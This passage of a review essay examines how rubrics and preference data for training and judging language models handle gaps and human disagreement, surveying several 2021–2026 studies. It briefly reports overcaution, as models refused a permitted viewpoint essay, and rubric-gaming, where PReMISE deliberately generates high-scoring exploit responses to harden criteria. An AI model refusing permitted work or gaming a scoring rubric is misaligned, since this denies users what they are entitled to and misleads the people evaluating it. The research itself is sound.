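1. The model in training and a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the version from the previous step, each write several answers to a prompt.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, reads eight pairs of these answers and looks for meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
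3. It turns the differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A grading model marks each answer as meeting or failing every criterion, old and new. The answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all positive weights.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the answers that score above average for that prompt more likely.

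The researchers also give a mathematical argument for filling gaps in a rubric. Suppose that a response's true value is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and that the rubric lists only some of them:

true reward = Σ wᵢfᵢ (listed criteria) + Σ wⱼfⱼ (missing criteria)

Each f is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient, the direction that most increases the average reward. With an incomplete rubric, this direction is slightly wrong, and Rezaei and colleagues prove that

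gradient error ≤ G × Σ|wⱼ|

where the sum covers the missing criteria and G measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to its parameters. The bound holds because each f is at most 1, so the missing part of the reward can't be larger than the missing weights put together. If criteria with weights of 3 and 2 are missing, the error is at most 5G, and adding the first reduces this limit to 2G.

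The actual error may be much smaller than the bound. If every answer already meets a missing criterion, leaving it out does no harm, because training responds only to differences in reward. The bound also assumes that the new criterion is true and has the right weight, since a false criterion adds its own error.

The argument also assumes a single true reward, which matters more for disagreement. Suppose half the annotators would weight explanations at 3 and the other half at −3. Adding the criterion with a weight of 3 removes the first group's error but doubles the bound for the second group, from 3G to 6G. A developer therefore can't use the bound to decide whether to add a criterion that divides people.

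The researchers trained one version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 1,500 general prompts and another on 1,864 expert questions in science and maths. The table shows results for criteria drawn from pairs that included answers from the previous training step. The GPQA scores come from the version trained on expert questions.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA accuracy |
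|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| With criteria from pairs of answers | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Adding the criteria to human-written rubrics improved results on every measure, but mostly by a few points. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 points after adjustment for length, so most of it could come from longer answers. The gain on GPQA, a test of 198 difficult science questions, is about four more correct answers.

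Criteria drawn from pairs of answers also did better than criteria drawn from single answers, perhaps because comparing two answers reveals qualities that a reader of one would overlook. That would fit what Shankar and colleagues saw. But the single answers all came from the starting model, whereas the pairs included answers from the model in training, so the pairs may have done better only because they included more recent answers.

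These new criteria come from differences between responses, not between annotators. No person reads the pairs, and o3-mini determines which differences matter and how much. A pair can yield several new criteria even if every annotator would choose the same response. The experiment suggests that gaps in a rubric worsen results and that comparing responses is a practical way to find them. It doesn't show whether pairs that divide annotators are more useful for this than other pairs.

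*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, which fills gaps in a draft rubric before training starts. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the draft. Another model reads the answer without seeing the rubric and lists what a good answer would still need. Relevant omissions become new criteria. A model trained on the resulting rubrics scored 4.5 percent higher on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competing generator.

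*Rubricon* uses no human preferences either. It checks the direction of a criterion by comparing a stronger language model with a weaker one, and drops the criterion if the weaker model meets it noticeably more often. This filter is reasonable for accuracy but risky for matters of taste. If weaker models write shorter answers, the filter could remove brevity from the rubric even if many users want it.

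### Rewriting the clauses that divide judges

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, started from disagreement between LLM judges rather than human annotators. If judges disagree where a rubric is unclear, a developer could use their verdicts to find the unclear clauses and rewrite them without collecting human labels. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the evaluation began.

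Their five judges were three Claude models, a small OpenAI model and a small Google model. The judges graded news summaries from the SummEval dataset, medical answers from HealthBench, and chat replies from the USR dataset. People had already rated all of these. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into short clauses, while HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria.

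On a fifth of the data, each of the five judges marked every clause as passed, failed or not applicable and explained why. The researchers then calculated how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts on each clause. For each quality, the editor read the cases that had split the judges, along with their explanations, and rewrote the most contested clauses, up to five and never more than half of the total. Where possible, the researchers attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

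Extra wording and examples can raise agreement wherever someone adds them, so an improvement after these edits wouldn't prove that the contested clauses were the problem. As a control, the researchers had the same editor rewrite an equal number of the other clauses, chosen at random, with the same instructions and the same rule for adding examples. If rewriting the contested clauses helps more than rewriting the random ones, the choice of clauses matters.

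The table shows the effect of rewriting the contested clauses, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges, and the measure of agreement with people differs by dataset.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original rubric | Alpha, compared with random-clause control | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
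| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, disagreement was a good guide to which clauses the judges read differently. Rewriting those clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting random ones made little difference. However, the judges' scores moved no closer to the experts' average rating. On the other two datasets, no change in alpha reached the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the drop was not significant after correction for nine comparisons.

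On all three datasets, the control rubric agreed with people slightly better than the rubric with rewritten contested clauses. The gaps were small (0.022, 0.007 and 0.012) and each interval included zero, so this is only weak evidence that the targeted edits did harm.

The list format may explain part of the disappointing result on SummEval. Splitting the rubric into a list alone lowered agreement with the experts from 0.501 to 0.480. Rewriting the contested clauses brought agreement back up to 0.494, and rewriting random clauses raised it to 0.516. Both kinds of editing may have helped a little, but the data contain no evidence that targeting the contested clauses helped more.

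Agreement can rise without accuracy when a rewritten clause settles an ambiguity the wrong way. Suppose a clause asks for "only important information", and the judges split over a summary that names a minor witness. The editor rewrites the clause to exclude minor witnesses, and all five judges now mark the summary down. If the experts thought the name was worth including, the judges now agree on the wrong answer. The editor couldn't have detected this because it had no access to the experts' judgments. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

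The null results on HealthBench are less informative because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria. Those five covered 15 percent of the test cases, so agreement on those cases would have had to rise by roughly 0.33 to raise overall agreement by 0.05.

Some of the judges' disagreement was also plain error. When the researchers repeated part of the SummEval test, the OpenAI model gave a different score in about a quarter of comparisons between runs. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fail a response if it asked follow-up questions. It correctly explained that the response failed for this reason, then recorded a pass. This is like an annotator's misclick, and a clearer definition of quality wouldn't prevent it.

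### Would the same thing happen with people?

The result may not carry over to annotators. Disagreement among LLM judges about a clause shows how models read it, but when annotators disagree, some of them may hold the preference that the developer is trying to learn, and the developer can ask them about it. The four annotators who preferred the long answer about the wine stain could say whether they valued its explanation of hot water, which would give an editor more information than Han and Kim's editor had.

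The results also depend on which human scores the judges are compared with. On SummEval, Han and Kim compared the judges with the average of three experts' scores. If only one expert applied a criterion, adding it to the rubric could move the judges away from that average even if it described that expert's view correctly. A study of human disagreement would also need to compare the judges' scores under the new rubric with those of individual annotators.

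But people can also converge on the wrong reading. Aroyo and Welty found that longer guidelines removed disagreement between annotators without improving their labels. Han and Kim's experiment is therefore good evidence against evaluating a new criterion by how much it raises agreement, whoever the judges are, but much weaker evidence against criteria that annotators help to write.

### Discarding contested criteria instead

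A developer could also respond to a contested criterion by dropping it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how consistently several LLM judges apply it:

measurability = (1 + number of responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of responses judged)

At the strictest setting, a criterion must score at least 0.8 to stay in the rubric. A criterion stays if the judges all agree on nine responses out of ten, which gives it a score of 10/12, or 0.83, but agreement on only eight gives it 0.75, which is too low. On one set of financial tasks, 286 of 624 criteria were kept under this rule.

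On a set of legal tasks, filtering raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. This result isn't comparable to Han and Kim's, though it looks better, because the filter changes which questions the judges answer. Removing hard questions can raise agreement even if the judges don't improve, just as dropping contested ratings could for HelpSteer2.

Agreement between judges was also a poor predictor of which legal criteria they applied the way people did. For the legal criteria, where people supplied the correct labels, the correlation between a criterion's measurability and the judges' accuracy was only 0.127. It was 0.558 and 0.589 on two sets of financial tasks, where a language model supplied the labels. The judges marked legal criteria as met 56 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people, and a filter based on consensus can't detect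 leniency that all the judges share.

A short list of criteria that judges apply consistently may be better for ranking models efficiently. Chen and colleagues also use statistics from educational testing to choose the most informative criteria, which cut the number needed for one ranking from 131 to 49. But they point out that the method can't recover a criterion missing from the original list. It therefore doesn't help find unstated criteria, and it may remove criteria that matter precisely because people apply them differently.

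### Letting human judgements correct the rubric

The editor in Han and Kim's experiment had no human judgements, but other researchers have used such judgements to decide which criteria to keep. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics from preference pairs. A language model reads 1,000 pairs and lists 5 to 15 ways the responses in each pair differ. The method then merges similar items until about 20 criteria remain. On one dataset, it reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711 and then to 20.

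The first version of the rubric favours criteria that often distinguish two responses, even if they don't predict which one is preferred. Roy and colleagues therefore add a filter that keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it often enough. With this filter, LLM judges predicted the preferred response in 68.6 percent of new pairs, up from 65.0 percent. These figures are averages over three judges and four datasets. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains preferences from a language model instead of people.

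The improvement shows that preferences can correct a rubric, but it only brought the method level with five others, including Inverse Constitutional AI, whose rubrics reached between 67.5 and 68.7 percent. The smallest of the three judges did better with no rubric than with the corrected one, so sensible criteria don't always make a judge more accurate.

The filter is also a problem for studying disagreement because, like the filter in Inverse Constitutional AI, it can discard a criterion that half the annotators favour and the other half oppose. Roy and colleagues give length as an example. Many pairs differ in length, but the longer response is preferred only about half the time, so the filter drops length as a weak signal.

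*PReMISE* includes a second kind of repair that does rewrite criteria. One model writes responses that should score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, such as a fluent answer that invents a returns policy. Another model checks whether the high-scoring responses are really exploits. An editor model then uses these exploits to tighten the criterion's wording. The rate of successful exploits fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. Accuracy in predicting preferences barely changed, from 65.0 to 64.9 percent. Clearer wording can therefore make a rubric harder to exploit without making it better at predicting what people prefer.

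### Learning from comments

A preference shows which response won, while a comment can also show what the reader objected to and where. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) infer a rubric from comments that reviewers attached to particular passages in documents. They test the rubric by having a language model predict the reviewers' comments on passages it hasn't seen. During training, another model compares each prediction with the real comment and revises the criteria that led to mistakes.

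For one set of research proposals, this process expanded the rubric from five criteria to nine. One addition, which few readers would dispute, was that a literature review should compare papers instead of just listing them.

Across nine tasks, the average score for predicted comments rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the revised one. The revised rubric raised scores by only 0.42 and 0.73 points over no rubric on the two tasks with real reviewers' comments. The gain averaged about 2.4 points on the other seven, where a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric. Recovering a rubric that someone used to generate the data is easier than working out criteria that a reviewer has never written down.

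The researchers also had a model revise poor documents using each rubric. After three rounds, documents met 4.30 more of the reference criteria with the revised rubric, compared with 3.41 more without a rubric. These tests used six of the artificial tasks, and language models did the scoring.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* doesn't address disagreement, and the comments on research proposals all came from one reviewer. But a developer could adapt the method by learning a separate rubric for each of several reviewers and comparing the rubrics. If one reviewer's rubric requires a comparison of papers and another's doesn't, that may be a criterion that only some people apply. The comments would also show which passages prompted the criterion, but not whether the second reviewer disagreed with it or just didn't comment.

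### Deciding what a criterion means before anyone scores

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked people to define a criterion themselves. They held hour-long online workshops with blind and partially sighted people in the United Kingdom and with people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed how images should depict objects they knew well, such as a guide cane, a snake boat and a drum called the mridangam. The researchers turned the participants' answers into rubrics and explored whether an LLM judge could apply them to new images.

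The study separates deciding what a concept means from building a way to measure it, a distinction taken from the social sciences. Han and Kim's editor did both at once when it rewrote a clause. In the study's workshops, people who use or grew up with an object first decided what a suitable picture of it should contain, and the researchers worked on automatic scoring afterward. They report several limitations of LLM judges in scoring, so settling what a criterion means doesn't guarantee that a model can apply it.

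Johnson and colleagues treated their participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone in their community. This is a sensible limit on what a workshop can establish, because people in the same community may want different things and a single agreed rubric could hide those differences.

### Finding gaps in written specifications

AI companies also write down how their models should behave, in documents often called model specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to find weak points in OpenAI's specification. (This is a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*.)

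They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. They measured how much the models disagreed by calculating the standard deviation of the ratings for each value and taking the larger of the two.

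The researchers then had three LLM judges check answers from five OpenAI models against the specification. All five models broke or arguably broke it on 0.7 percent of the requests where they disagreed least, and on 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most. When five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them, and the researchers found requests where two principles conflicted. But difficult requests could also cause both disagreement and mistakes, even if the specification had no flaws.

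Some disagreements pointed to a missing criterion. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others only refused. The judges found that every answer complied with the specification, so the specification gave no basis for preferring the more helpful refusals. A developer could add a criterion for this, such as offering a safe alternative when one exists.

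The judges often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. In one case, a science curriculum left out evolution at a parent's request. One judge saw no false statements in it, while another thought the omission broke the rule about factual accuracy. Clarifying the rule could settle whether it covers omissions, but someone would have to decide which reading OpenAI wants.

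Looking for disagreement also misses problems on which the models agree. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers say broke a rule about presenting any point of view on request. Similarly, annotators may all follow a rule that isn't in their instructions, and looking for disagreement wouldn't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and more examples where judges disagree. Their results identify where a specification may need work but don't show that rewriting it would improve a model.

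### From human disagreement to better results

A full test would start with preference pairs on which annotators disagree, use them to write a new criterion, and show that the criterion improves evaluation or training on new data. None of the studies reviewed here does all of this. Han and Kim come closest, but they start from disagreement between LLM judges and use another model to resolve it. Roy et al. and Yoshida et al. use human judgements or comments and test on new data, but they don't look for what makes people disagree. Rezaei et al. train a model on new criteria written without input from annotators.

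Such a study could use Han and Kim's control. A developer could interview annotators on both sides of 50 split pairs and write ten criteria from their reasons, then do the same for 50 pairs on which everyone agreed. If both sets of criteria improve predictions equally on new prompts with new annotators, the benefit comes from talking to annotators, and split pairs have no special value.

The study would also have to measure accuracy separately on the pairs that involve the criterion. If there are few such pairs, knowing who applies the criterion can barely change overall accuracy, as with the preference for paragraphs over lists. But if 40 percent of annotators go against the majority on those pairs, accuracy on them could rise by up to 40 percentage points.

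## Which discovered criteria should a system adopt?

A criterion can predict annotators' choices well and still be a bad rule for an assistant. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate on LMArena by 31 points. In the clearest cases, the request was toxic and the winning response was often unsafe. This finding describes LMArena's voters, but an assistant also serves people who never voted and affects people who never use it. Its developer therefore still has to decide whether to give those voters what they want.

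Some discovered criteria are not what annotators meant. The apparent dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment, for example, was probably mostly a dislike of irrelevant advice. Other criteria, such as a taste for flattery, are real but hard to defend.

### Six ways to respond

The right response depends on why annotators disagreed.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criterion into the instructions | The instructions allow two readings and the developer wants one of them | Whether a refusal should suggest a safe alternative |
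| Ask the user | The prompt leaves out a fact | Whether "Pretend you are a postgresql server" calls for a character or a simulation |
| Personalise | People have stable tastes, and following them harms nobody | Paragraphs or lists |
| Offer several answers | More than one answer is acceptable, depending on how people see the question | Whether Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 or 1963 |
| Protect a minority view | A smaller group needs something that most people would rather skip | The Pell Grant in college advice |
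| Reject the criterion | Annotators reward something harmful or irrelevant | Votes for unsafe answers over refusals |

One pair may call for several of these. In the wine-stain example, the fabric is a missing fact, while a preference for short answers may be a matter of taste. Asking about the fabric adds a turn for the user, which the assistant can often avoid. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to give a robust answer or a safe guess when a user's intent is unclear, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. The assistant could explain how to treat a fresh stain on cotton, say that it has assumed cotton, and offer instructions for silk.

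A system can protect a minority without giving it its first choice. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the grant out was worth 1 to the 60 percent majority, and explaining it was worth 10 to everyone else. Suppose a third answer mentions the grant in one sentence and links to the details, and the majority values it at 0.9 and the minority at 8. Its average value is 3.74, slightly below the 4 of the full explanation. But each of the original answers is worth nothing to one of the groups, while the third is worth at least 0.9 to both. A developer who wants to maximize the value to the worst-off group would choose the third.

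That rule would also protect a group that wanted something harmful. Saravanan and colleagues' rule for deciding whether to average, personalise or ask has a similar problem, because it depends only on how settled people's preferences are and how often they decline to choose. Under that rule, a settled taste for unsafe answers would be a reason to personalise. Developers need some other basis for rejecting a criterion.

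### Overruling the votes

Movva and colleagues tested what happens when a developer rejects a discovered criterion. They selected the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, in which one response refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Users had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe response. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a small reward model on the edited data, and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

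With the original labels, the reward model picked the right response on 8.9 percent of the safety questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, so it had evidently learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, it scored 46.2 percent, and its accuracy on other subjects, such as maths and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

This is a large effect for a small edit, although the edited model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The benchmark's answers also reflect its creators' view of what is safe. So the experiment shows that a developer can move a reward model towards a chosen standard with a small edit, but the standard must be justified separately. Reversing a vote against a refusal is easy to justify when the request is toxic. Reversing every such vote would be much harder to justify, since users have good reason to dislike a model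 that refuses harmless requests, and the reversals could teach the model to refuse more of them.

A second LMArena preference is less clear-cut. Responses that avoided sexual or intimate descriptions had a predicted win rate 14 points lower, even after Movva and colleagues removed pairs with an explicit refusal. They list this preference as potentially unsafe, but some voters may have been adults who wanted harmless fiction.

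A reversed label also records a choice that no one made. If a developer keeps the original vote next to the new label, they can reconsider the reversal later, and others can see where the company overruled its users.

The same decision affects which language model looks best. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's rankings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain that large turns an even match into one the model should win about 66 percent of the time.

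### Personalising one taste at a time

For their second intervention, Movva and colleagues personalised the preference for paragraphs or lists in Community Alignment. They chose this preference because annotators differ over it most and following it carries little risk. They first fitted a general model to the half of the annotators who had labelled the least. Then they used between 1 and 16 conversations from each remaining annotator to estimate that person's slope for paragraphs, and predicted their choices in other conversations.

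A few conversations say little about anyone's taste, so the method pulls each personal estimate towards the average. Roughly,

personal slope = w × slope from the person's own choices + (1 − w) × average slope

w = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The average slope for paragraphs was −0.37 and the spread 0.42. Suppose a new annotator's first few choices suggest a slope of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.84. Then w is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.18, so the model still predicts that she will lean towards lists. If more conversations halve the standard error and her choices still suggest 0.60, w rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 0.12, so the model now predicts that she will prefer paragraphs.

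The gain in AUROC grew with the number of conversations and reached its maximum of 1.1 percent at 16. Choosing the conversations in which the format of the responses differed most reduced the number needed. The 1.1 percent gain is an average, and someone who can't stand bullet points would presumably notice a larger difference.

The main objection to personalisation is that it can reinforce what a user already believes. A model that learns every preference in a user's votes will also learn a preference for answers that agree with the user's politics. Movva and colleagues reply that a developer can personalise named features, such as format, and leave political ones alone. Developers can't make this choice with a method that learns one opaque score per user, because nobody knows which preferences the score contains.

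The reply depends on the features being named accurately, though. Another feature that divided annotators, "practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique", affects what users learn, even though it sounds like a preference about style. A user who always gets practical answers about housing will hear less about housing policy. A developer would have to read pairs with high values of a feature before deciding it is safe to personalise.

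### One standard or a record of views?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) argues that developers should settle part of this question before labeling begins. In descriptive annotation, people record their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the single view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs descriptive data, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive data. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but think that data collected without choosing between them has no clear use.

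They illustrated the difference with 60 annotators, who judged whether 200 Twitter posts were hateful. They divided the annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

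People who received only a short definition agreed no more than people who gave their own opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. People asked to apply a standard that isn't spelled out apparently give their personal views. Many preference datasets resemble the short-definition group, since they ask which response is more helpful and leave annotators to decide much of what "helpful" means. Developers may then treat the votes as applications of a standard that annotators never had.

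The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply detailed guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines describe hate speech well. Similarly, Han and Kim's LLM judges agreed more after an edit without getting closer to the experts. Guidelines also always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement, so setting a standard doesn't eliminate unstated criteria. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) usefully proposes recording the guideline behind each label. If no guideline supported an annotator's choice between two responses, that choice would be a good place to look for an unstated criterion.

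In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) defend the opposite priority, that developers should preserve variation between annotators for its own sake. They recommend recruiting annotators who reflect the population the model will serve, releasing each annotator's labels, and collecting ratings, corrections and demonstrations as well as pairwise comparisons.

One of their examples asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One annotator preferred a response that answered no, and another preferred a response that called the question open. Xu and colleagues would keep both votes. A company that wants its assistant to express uncertainty would train it to give the second response. These aims are compatible, because the dataset can record both views while the assistant follows one standard. They conflict only if the developer expects the assistant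 to serve every recorded view.

Xu and colleagues can't value all variation in preferences. They exclude careless labels and misread instructions, but those exclusions don't cover a user who deliberately votes for advice on how to hurt someone. Somebody has to decide that this preference isn't legitimate, and valuing variation for its own sake gives them no basis for deciding.

A single standard can also hide whose judgement it reflects. If an assistant always treats machine sentience as an open question, users can't tell whether this reflects the evidence, the annotators or the company. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines make the chosen view visible, so people can challenge it. This works only if people can read the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues mention that the 300-page rules for Facebook's moderators reached the press through a whistleblower in 2021. They also warn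 that whoever writes the guidelines may disregard minority views if people who hold those views aren't involved.

### When several answers will do

Asking people to pick the better response can make them appear to disagree when they don't. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. An annotator might accept either date, but a forced choice makes them pick one, and a reward model then learns to score the other lower.

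Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge responses to prompts about subjects such as language, religion and work. Participants could mark any number of the three responses to a prompt as acceptable, including none, and gave a short reason each time. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, which produced 321 sets of judgements. In 70 percent of the sets, the participant accepted more than one response. On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants. Training only on the most widely accepted response to each prompt would discard the other acceptable ones.

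The 79 percent is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 ratings, or 65 percent. Suppose each rating were an independent random draw with a 65 percent chance of acceptance:

P(at least two of three people accept a response) = 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72

P(at least two of three responses reach that level) = 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

Without rounding, the second figure is 80 percent, almost exactly what Chua and colleagues found. The result therefore follows from how readily people accepted responses, so it can't show that they shared coherent views of the question. The participants' reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, some accepted a response because it balanced moral principle with career obligations, even though the winning response gave more pragmatic advice.

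For most people in this study, a single well-chosen answer would have been good enough, and the main loss from discarding the other responses was variety. The participant accepted the winning response in 286 of the 321 sets (89 percent) and rejected all three responses in another six. In the remaining 29 sets (9 percent), the participant rejected the winner but would have accepted another response. All three participants accepted the winner in each of the four examples that the paper sets out in detail, including the one about Gaza.

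That loss can still matter during training. If a reward model learns from a forced choice that 1963 is the worse answer, it may penalise that answer even when the user is asking about Sabah. Labelling each answer as acceptable or not would avoid this, but developers would still need comparisons to learn which acceptable answers are better. A system can sometimes offer several answers in one response, since a single sentence can give both dates and explain the difference.

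### What OpenAI changed after asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public judgements to revise the company's written standard, the *Model Spec*. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four responses to each prompt. They also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the *Model Spec*, and OpenAI looked for prompts where the model's ranking differed from the participants' rankings.

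People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80 percent may partly reflect the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences, so it doesn't measure only support for the document.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the differences into proposals. In one, a language model suggested changes to the document and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported the proposals. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the value participants placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's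 staff then reviewed the proposals and distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the document already intended, from changes of principle.

One clarification concerned political writing. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new text, which appears in the October 2025 *Model Spec*, allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, candidate or party, with the same limit on manipulation. Under it, the assistant may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

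OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. Many participants favoured political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards. The October version still ruled out erotica except in contexts such as science, history and art.

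The decision on tailored political content shows why votes on individual responses can't settle every rule. A person ranking one persuasive letter may find it harmless, but a million letters, each written for a different voter, could distort an election. Participants judged each case separately, so they had no occasion to weigh that risk. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss any popular proposal it disliked. Explaining the risk to participants and asking them again would be more convincing. OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to them, and lists this among the study's limitations.

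The study also provides little information about criteria that divide the public, because OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later work.

### When people know their votes count

People who know that their votes will shape an assistant may have a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a reward model ranks responses by their average probability of winning. Suppose it compares the short and long answers about the wine stain with a third that says to throw the shirt away. Everyone thinks the third is the worst, while 60 percent prefer the short answer and 40 percent the long one. The 40 percent can help the long answer by pretending to prefer throwing the shirt away to the short answer:

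| Answer | Average chance of winning, honest votes | Average chance of winning, 40% misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Long | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Throw the shirt away | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The long answer now comes first, against the majority's wishes. If the majority responds in kind, by voting for "throw the shirt away" over the long answer, the short answer wins again. But "throw the shirt away" then comes second, so the reward model will prefer it to careful advice.

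Strategic votes would also mislead anyone looking for unstated criteria. The 40 percent would give the same false answer each time the pair was repeated, so it would look like a stable preference. A developer might then invent a criterion to explain why so many people seem to want to throw away a shirt.

Paid annotators probably have little reason to misreport their preferences. They seldom know how the developer will combine their votes, and one person's choices hardly affect a dataset of thousands of pairs. The risk is greater when the public knows that its answers may change a company's rules, and when an organised group cares about the result. A developer can reduce the risk by putting each proposed criterion to a separate yes-or-no vote. With only two options and a simple majority, voting against your preferred option can never help it win, but whoever writes the proposals decides what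 people can vote for.
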